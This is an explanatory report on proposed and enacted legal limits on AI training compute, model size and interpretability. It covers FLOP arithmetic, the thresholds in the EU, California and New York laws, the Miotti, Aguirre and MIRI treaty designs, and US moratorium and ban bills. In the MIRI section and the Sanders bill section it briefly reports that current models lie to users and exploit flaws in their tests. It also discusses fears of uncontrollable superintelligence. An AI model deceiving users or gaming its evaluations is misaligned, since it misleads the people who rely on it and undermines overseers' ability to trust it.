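# Legal limits on computing power, model size and unexplainable AI: proposals, costs and loopholes

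## What would be limited, and how it is measured

Legal limits on advanced AI regulate how a developer builds a model, in addition to any rules on how people later use it. The proposals concern the computing power used to make the model, the number of adjustable values inside it, and whether its makers can explain how it works. The European Union, California and New York already use computing power to identify the models whose developers have extra legal duties. Some researchers and campaigners want to go further and make it illegal to build any model using more than a set amount of computing power.

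A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a pattern called the architecture. Training sets these numbers by running the model on a large amount of data and adjusting them in response (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). For a language model, the data is mostly text, which software first cuts into tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. The model predicts the next token, then the training software measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens.

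Developers train in stages. Pre-training comes first, on a broad mass of text, and gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training refines the result. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest assistants. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers.)

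Inference is the process of running a user's input through a finished model, whose parameters stay fixed. A single request takes far less computing power than a training run, but the total for a system with hundreds of millions of users can exceed the training figure by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. In debates about regulation, "compute" without a qualifier usually means only the total used for training.

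### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the work done per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards, to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about four more. So a model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs

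6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, gives the same figure for a real model in Meta's Llama 3 family, and 3.8 × 10^25 for the much larger Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. If a developer halves the parameters and doubles the tokens, the total compute stays the same. A limit on parameters is therefore a different rule from a limit on compute, even though models with more parameters tend to use more compute. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token, which can be a small fraction of the whole.

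The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would occupy about 33,000 such chips for a week. In practice it would take longer, because chips in a large cluster are idle part of the time, waiting for data and for each other. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture and the data when it can, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains, because estimating from hardware requires guessing how busy the chips were. Epoch's figures count operations on low-precision and high-precision numbers equally, although chips perform the former considerably faster.

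Adding up a model's training compute is easier than deciding which work to count. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training. They reported that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would require a new measurement each time. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

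A recital to the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes a cumulative total of computing power that includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's governor vetoed, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model.

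Expert opinion has shifted towards the broader count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission co-written by Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with exclusions based on stated criteria. It noted that the old boundaries had blurred because newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation, and companies update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a revised one.

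Even a broad count of training compute can leave out the experiments that lead up to the final training run. Epoch AI counted only the final run when it compared two OpenAI models, and on that measure GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had likely used more once those experiments were included. The way a law defines total compute can therefore determine whether a model is above or below a legal limit.

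### Why regulate an input

Lawmakers look to compute because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources spent on training and the quality of the resulting model. Quality is usually measured by loss, the model's average error when predicting text it has not seen before. If a developer raises compute and splits the increase sensibly between more parameters and more data, loss falls along a smooth curve, and each tenfold increase cuts the error that training can remove by roughly the same fraction. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at real tasks, though much less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, in which early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is linked even less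 directly to possible harm, which depends on what the abilities are and who uses them. Nobody can measure that harm before the model exists, but a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider such as the company renting out the chips can help to check it. Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter for those reasons, though they call it an imperfect proxy for risk.

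### Ceilings, triggers and limits on hardware

A law can use the same number as a ceiling or as a trigger. A ceiling, or cap, forbids building any model above it. A trigger allows building such a model but attaches duties, such as testing it or reporting it to an authority. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU has a trigger at 10^25 FLOP, so the developer of a model that size must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and keep it secure, but may still offer it to customers. A ceiling at 10^25 would have made training GPT-4 illegal. Licensing falls between the two, since developers need an authority's permission before building a model above the threshold.

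Both ceilings and triggers can also apply to hardware capacity, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled; by that analogy, capacity is the car's top speed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon and Anthropic have in New Carlisle, is equivalent to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so at full speed the whole site would pass 10^26 FLOP in under two days and 10^27 in about 17. No real run sustains full speed, but a cluster a hundredth of that size could still reach 10^26 in a matter of months. A limit on total operations therefore applies to a small cluster that runs for long enough, while a limit on capacity applies to a large one even when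 it is idle or serving customers. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office, included both kinds of rule. It required reports on models above 10^26 operations and, separately, on computing clusters above a certain speed.

According to Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Each company would voluntarily commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

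A legal interpretability condition would bar developers from building or releasing a model unless they could explain how its internal workings produce its behaviour. Interpretability has no unit of measurement like the FLOP for computation, so the law would have to define what counts as an adequate explanation and who judges it.

### The numbers, and the models above them

Four round numbers recur in the debate, each ten times the one before. Two are proposed ceilings and two are triggers in enacted laws, although New York's act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

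| Training compute | Where it appears | Forbids or triggers | A model for scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | A proposed international treaty | Forbids | DeepSeek-V2, 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Triggers duties | GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Triggers duties | Grok-3, about 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 10^27 FLOP | A proposed higher ceiling | Forbids | GPT-6 Astra, about 9.4 × 10^26, just below |

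Compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). At that pace, the largest training runs move down one row of the table about every 17 months.

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It includes another 22 that are probably below that threshold but that Epoch AI could not confidently rule out. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), developers released roughly two models of that size a month during 2024, each costing tens of millions of dollars to train. The total must be well above 33 by now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

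At least three models are estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP, and no estimate has reached 10^27. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first to pass 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, although commentators often wrote that year that no model had done so. Its successor, Grok 4, is at about 5 × 10^26. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, as Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may be a fourth model above 10^26. Epoch AI puts it at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels that figure speculative and thinks the true value probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

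An exact count is not yet possible because developers often don't publish their compute figures. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The available figures are also imprecise. Epoch AI intends its "confident" estimates to be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. With a confident estimate of 9.4 × 10^26, for example, the true value could be well above 10^27.

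Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, in many cases far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the discussion forum LessWrong, the figure includes post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. That seems right, and if so, people outside the company cannot tell whether some of the world's strongest models are above or below the 10^26 line.

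## The case for a legal ceiling on computing power

Developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, but nobody can say which abilities the finished model will have. Supporters of a legal ceiling fear that a training run will produce artificial superintelligence, a system substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, and that its developers will be unable to control it. Because they don't know which run that would be, they want governments to forbid training above an amount of compute that still looks safe.

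### Why stop at a number

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the argument at length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California. They point out that a model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from code written by engineers, and that nobody can adjust the parameters by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Current models lie to users and exploit flaws in their tests even though developers try to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect this problem to be harder to solve in systems that can outwit people, when a failure could be permanent.

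Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would be reason enough to halt, since regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

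A more direct rule would limit what a model can do. OpenAI asked for something like this on 30 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may surpass people, and prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would also prefer to limit capabilities, but its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* objects that people can only learn a model's capabilities after training it, when containing it may no longer be possible. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, adds in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a company that has paid for an expensive system will be under enormous pressure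 to use it, and that someone may leak or steal it. A model that can do AI research could also find training methods that need less compute, which would weaken whatever limit remained. Governments would then have to police the running of models as well as their training, which Scher and colleagues consider far more invasive.

A limit on compute avoids the timing problem because the developer chooses the amount in advance. A company is therefore unlikely to exceed it by accident, as it might with a limit on abilities. Training at the frontier also needs thousands of specialised chips, whose supply depends on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Aguirre compares large amounts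 of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily.

There is also a legal reason to set a numerical limit. Aguirre argues that grey areas are tolerable in rules for technology that governments should manage, but that definitions need to be as precise as possible for technology they should prohibit. Superintelligence has no precise definition. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. Their draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to establish how much compute the run used.

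Supporters want the rule to bind everyone because they see the danger as a race that no participant can leave on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

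This reasoning supports having a limit more strongly than it supports any particular limit. It also depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how suddenly it would come. Someone who expects dangerous abilities to appear gradually, with time to react, could accept every fact about chips and still prefer to test each model as it arrives. Compute is also an indirect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as evidence that rivals can agree on a number. But kilotons measure the explosion itself, while a FLOP count measures only one ingredient of a model. MIRI concedes that a model made with less compute can be more capable if it has better data and algorithms.

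### Three designs

Andrea Miotti, then at Conjecture, a London AI company, put the idea into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Aguirre's March 2025 essay combines a much higher ceiling with liability rules and licensing. MIRI's November 2025 agreement is the most detailed of the three.

| | Miotti | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
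| Training forbidden above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models |
| Duties begin at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP |
| Hardware and running speed | States declare large concentrations of chips | No AI system may run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in registered facilities |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Illegal to possess or use | None at the time | Still usable |
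| The ceiling can rise when | An international agency has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely | An international agency judges it safe, for instance because of provable guarantees | Alignment research has a years-long record of success, among other conditions |

Miotti's draft is the harshest towards existing models. States would prohibit developing, transferring, possessing or using any system above 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. The treaty would have made it illegal to use GPT-4, which was already on sale and well above that limit. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute, which would cover a dangerous system built with little compute. The parties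 would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected would have to be lowered as methods improved.

The draft counts only 32-bit operations. Developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and Miotti gives no rule for converting between them. Scher and colleagues solve this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. Miotti still wants a prohibition, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

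Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is meant only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and thinks a cap would have to be quite low to stop AI that could severely disrupt society. His second cap limits running speed to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s, because a system can also become dangerous by working very fast.

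For systems below the caps, Aguirre relies on legal liability. He argues that the worst risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. The developer of such a system would face strict liability, meaning it would owe damages for harm even if no one proved fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so each company responsible for the system could be held liable for all the damages, and the companies would have to divide them among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the most egregious cases. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable, or that its compute was at most a tenth of the caps.

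Licensing requirements would depend on the same three properties. Aguirre's example of a system strong only in intelligence is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developer could train it without permission but might need a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, before releasing it. The developer of a system strong in two properties would have to register the training and submit to independent audits. The developer of a system strong in all three would need approval of a safety plan before training began. Training would be forbidden outright only above the caps, until an international agreement lifted them.

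Aguirre's plan could start without a treaty. The US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and could withdraw the request if other countries refused to follow. Within about a year, it would require developers to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and chip makers to build controls into their hardware. A later agreement among the countries that host advanced chip manufacturing would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency and the signatories would agree on limits that would have legal force in those countries, and the agency could later lower or raise them.

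Aguirre set the proposed cap above every model that existed in March 2025, so it would not have restricted companies at first. Models have since nearly reached it. GPT-6 Astra may already exceed it, especially under Aguirre's definition of training compute, which would count more computation than the usual one.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, each holding a veto, and aim to bring in every other state. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the agreement would restrict research into better ones. Above 10^24, training would be illegal, although the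 coalition's technical body could authorise exceptions for activities it judged safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The agreement could last for decades.

MIRI's ceiling is well below the compute used to train many existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. All of them would remain legal to run. Many have published parameters, so anyone can hold a copy and no government could recall them. To try to prevent large improvements to models that predate it, the agreement separately limits any further training of them to 10^23 FLOP. At first, the best new general-purpose model a company could lawfully train would probably be worse than the ones it already had.

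### How MIRI's chip limit and training limit fit together

A ban on large training runs would be hard to apply if anyone could do one on unregistered chips. MIRI's hardware limit is meant to make that impractically slow. Scher and colleagues would allow unregistered clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Suppose that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and spends 40% of its time on useful work:

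16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

MIRI itself estimates two years, because it assumes 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The same calculation gives the time needed to reach the other two limits.

| Limit | 16-bit arithmetic, 40% use | 8-bit arithmetic, 50% use |
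|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (further training of older models banned) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP (all training banned) | 5 years | 2 years |

By comparison, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in about a month at 40% use. The hardware limit therefore protects the main ceiling fairly well, as long as nobody links several small clusters, which the agreement also forbids. Better chips wouldn't change these times, because the limit is on total speed, not the number of chips, but they would make a cluster of the permitted size cheaper to buy.

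Protection for the 10^23 limit is much weaker. Someone with an unregistered cluster and a powerful open model could break it within a few months. This matters because further training builds on abilities that someone else has already paid to develop, and post-training now contributes a great deal to what models can do. A lower hardware limit would help, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision. But smaller clusters are harder to find, and MIRI already doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters of 16.

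### Why the ceilings differ a thousandfold

MIRI begins explaining its choice by saying it doesn't know how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws can't be used to find either number, because they predict loss rather than abilities. They also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving rapidly.

MIRI believes that the leading models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but might be close. It has some evidence for this. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving substantial help to novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotal reports described AI speeding up work inside the companies. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

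MIRI also allowed for delay, imagining the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. It cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, with newer data suggesting a faster decline. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years later would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 at the time of writing. A ceiling set at the 2025 frontier would therefore have allowed models much more capable than those of 2025 by the time it became law.

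There were two practical reasons to set the thresholds higher. The first was that larger runs are easier to detect, since 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 run. MIRI gave this little weight. The second was that MIRI wanted to leave hobbyists and ordinary computing alone, so it set the lower threshold at 10^22.

MIRI calls the result a gamble, and it involves two bets. The first is that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using methods that existed before the agreement. The second is that illicit research couldn't reduce the computation needed to 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody would be monitoring. The fog argument can't show whether either bet is sound, and taken alone it would justify a ceiling of 10^23 or 10^22 just as well. MIRI doesn't set the ceiling lower because the world would have to forgo valuable AI,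 and weighing that loss against an unknown danger is a matter of judgement.

Aguirre faces the same uncertainty, but his proposal has other safeguards. Regulators would examine safety cases, and the threat of strict liability would discourage companies from building the riskiest systems below the cap. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone, including a regulator, knows how to tell whether a very advanced system is safe. If they are right, governments can't rely on licensing, and the ceiling has to be low enough to work without it. Most of the thousandfold gap comes from this disagreement about whether regulators can judge the safety of such systems.

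The gap also affects whom the rule would constrain. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars when MIRI wrote, which is within reach of a start-up or a well-funded university. At the same price per operation, 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion dollars, so Aguirre's cap would directly constrain only a few very large companies, which he considers an advantage. But if the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a 10^24 run would match today's 10^27 run in a little over six years, and Aguirre's cap doesn't provide that margin.

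Miotti and MIRI proposed the same ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, two years apart, although Miotti had expected it to fall. If training efficiency tripled each year over that period, 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 could train a model roughly as capable as 10^25 FLOP could in late 2023, so MIRI's limit was looser in practice than Miotti's.

Developments in 2026 give some support to a low ceiling. Aguirre's cap would have permitted all the Claude models that, according to Anthropic's co-founder, advanced the frontier using less than 10^26 FLOP. But the same evidence also counts against having a ceiling at all, because if capability can rise that much without more compute, a fixed limit at any level is a less reliable guide to how capable the permitted models will be.

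### Freezing data centres

A government can also limit compute by restricting data centres. On 25 March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide, including projects already under way. The bill contains no FLOP figure.

The bill has two alternative definitions of an AI data centre. One covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The other covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling for individual components or at least 20 kilowatts of power per server rack. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of the servers and cooling, so 20 megawatts would supply around 14,000 of them. At 40% use, that many could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP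 in about seven months.

The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws that required federal review of AI products before release, protected against job losses and shared AI's economic gains widely. Any later data centre would have to avoid raising consumers' electricity bills or worsening climate change, and affected communities could reject it. During the moratorium, the Secretary of Commerce would block exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws.

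The bill would limit dangerous training only indirectly, by slowing the growth in compute that makes each year's largest runs bigger than the last. Existing centres could continue to operate, and the bill does not restrict what their owners train. Companies could continue to exceed every ceiling in the three designs using the New Carlisle site alone.

A moratorium on data centres has broader political support than a training cap, partly because its supporters have different motives. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives. In November 2026, after his party's heavy midterm losses, the Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Leading House Democrats joined the call days later. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems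 urge a national moratorium* (2026) links the backlash against data centres to energy costs and the environment. Someone who opposes a data centre for those reasons may not object to a large training run somewhere else. Congress hasn't passed either bill.

### A pause at 10^25 FLOP

The newest proposal with a numerical ceiling is also from Sanders. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from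 the department.

The number would therefore be a ceiling during the pause and the threshold for a licence afterwards. It equals the EU's trigger, and the largest known training run probably used more than 90 times as much computing power. The effect in the United States would be drastic during the pause, and the length of the pause would depend on how quickly a government could recruit the staff and write the rules.

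A second part of the bill would permanently ban AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also forbid certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These tests set no numerical threshold and are much vaguer than a FLOP count. A strict reading could cover models already on sale, some of which have lied to their users.

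Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, wanted a more measured approach and did not endorse the bill. Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory pause in one country without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues' estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months supports that objection. In response, the sponsors would make a worldwide ban an aim of US foreign policy, with export controls as one means of pressure.

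The bill did not yet have a number on the day Sanders unveiled it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Like the data centre bills, it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Senate where Republicans no longer hold the majority.

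## The case for limiting the number of parameters

Miotti, Aguirre and MIRI all set their ceilings in FLOP. A few people would cap the number of parameters in a model as well, or instead. Their proposals are mostly informal, and none is as detailed as MIRI's agreement.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) included a size limit in its proposal for a global treaty. The treaty would forbid training general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" unless someone could guarantee their safety. A system would fall under the ban if it had more than a trillion (10^12) parameters, if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or if its developers expected it to be more capable than GPT-4. An international agency would also have to approve training runs for models above a lower threshold, which PauseAI suggests setting at a billion parameters.

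PauseAI doesn't explain how it chose either number. Outsiders can't compare a trillion parameters with GPT-4, because OpenAI has never published that model's size. The billion-parameter threshold is very low. A model that small could train on about 1.7 trillion tokens before reaching 10^22 FLOP, the point at which MIRI's agreement would require developers to get approval.

*Cap Model Size for AI Safety*, a short forum post, suggests a cap of "a couple hundred billion parameters". Its writer thought that an AI with an IQ of 150 could do almost every human task, so the world would lose little by stopping there. Training software such as PyTorch would enforce the cap. Commenters pointed out that much of this software is open source, so users could work around the restriction. They also doubted that the first models of a given size would be within a factor of 10, or even 100, of the best possible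 at that size. One suggested capping the size of chips instead. The writer agreed that this would be easier to enforce but worried about ordinary people who only wanted to train simple models, and said "I haven't heard anybody else propose this".

Specialists have mostly preferred limits on compute to limits on parameters. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a compute threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues considered training cost and benchmark scores as alternatives to compute for the European Commission, but did not consider parameter counts.

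### Parameter counts in laws and drafts

Lawmakers have used parameter counts to help decide which models a rule covers, without forbidding models above a certain size.

In March 2024, a group of legal scholars and other experts in China published a draft AI law, which has no legal force. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) creates a category of "critical AI". This category includes foundation models (general models that developers can adapt to many uses) that reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". The draft sets no numerical thresholds. Developers of critical AI would have to set up a security management body, assess the risks at least once a year and prepare an emergency plan. Providers would also have to register with the government.

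The "and" in that definition may be an accident of translation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the same passage with "or", which could make a model critical because of its size alone, whereas "and" might exclude a very large model that few people use.

The EU treats the number of parameters as a secondary criterion. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities only when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The annex lists the number of parameters first, alongside data, compute and other factors, but sets no figure for it. Regulators can usually find out how many parameters a model has. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary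 by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that developers of general-purpose models must document the architecture and number of parameters, with some exceptions for open-source models.

The United States has used parameter counts as minimums. Executive Order 14110 (2023), since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as having at least tens of billions of parameters, among other features. A model with 5 billion parameters was therefore outside the definition, however dangerous its abilities. The NTIA, a US government agency, noted that AI researchers use the term "foundation model" without any such requirement. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in March 2026, would lower the minimum to a billion and apply it only "generally". Whether a company had to disclose information would then depend on other tests, such as dangerous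 capabilities, more than 10 million monthly users or more than 10^26 operations of training compute.

### What a size limit has in its favour

An inspector who has a model's file can count its parameters exactly, without having to trust the developer's account of how training went. The file stores the parameters in arrays of known dimensions, so a short program can multiply each array's dimensions and add the results. An array with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, for example, holds about 67 million parameters.

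Compute is harder to check after training, because a model's parameters don't reliably show how long the developer trained it. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from hardware and from architecture can differ by a factor of two. Without access to the hardware, a regulator can only check whether the developer's figures are consistent with each other and with other evidence.

This advantage would matter most for a ban on possessing a model, such as the one in Miotti's treaty. Police who found an unlabelled model on a seized computer could count its parameters the same day, but might never find out how much compute was used to train it. Inspectors do need the file itself, because someone who uses a model over the internet can't count its parameters. Companies guard these files closely, since anyone with a copy can run the model.

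Size also affects what hardware a user needs. To run quickly, a model has to fit in its chips' memory, and the memory required is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes, or at least two standard H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A cap on size could therefore limit how much hardware each copy needs, but it would not limit the number of copies.

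### Two models with the same compute

A cap on size can treat two models differently even if they took the same compute to train. A 35-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens takes the same 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP as a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion.

Suppose two models are trained with the same amount of compute, but one has half as many parameters and is trained on twice as much text. A compute ceiling would permit both or forbid both, while a cap of 50 billion parameters, set between their sizes, would stop only the larger model. The smaller model's additional training text makes up for at least part of the difference in ability.

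The smaller model also takes less computation to run. It needs about 70 billion operations to process a token, compared with 140 billion for the larger one, so the same chips could run roughly twice as many copies. At 16 bits it takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits on a single H100. A thief would have less data to copy, and inspectors would find the model harder to detect because it runs on less hardware. Someone who worries about AI systems spreading or working in large numbers might reasonably prefer the developer to build the larger model, which the cap forbids.

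The cap would still restrain developers to some extent. To spend 10^26 FLOP on a 50-billion-parameter model, a developer would need about 330 trillion tokens, 22 times as many as in the 70-billion-parameter example. Finding that much good text would be difficult, and each extra trillion tokens would improve a model of fixed size by less than the one before. Developers could instead reuse text, generate more of it with other models, or put the compute into reinforcement learning. A size cap therefore makes extra compute less useful but doesn't limit how long training can continue.

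### Which parameters count

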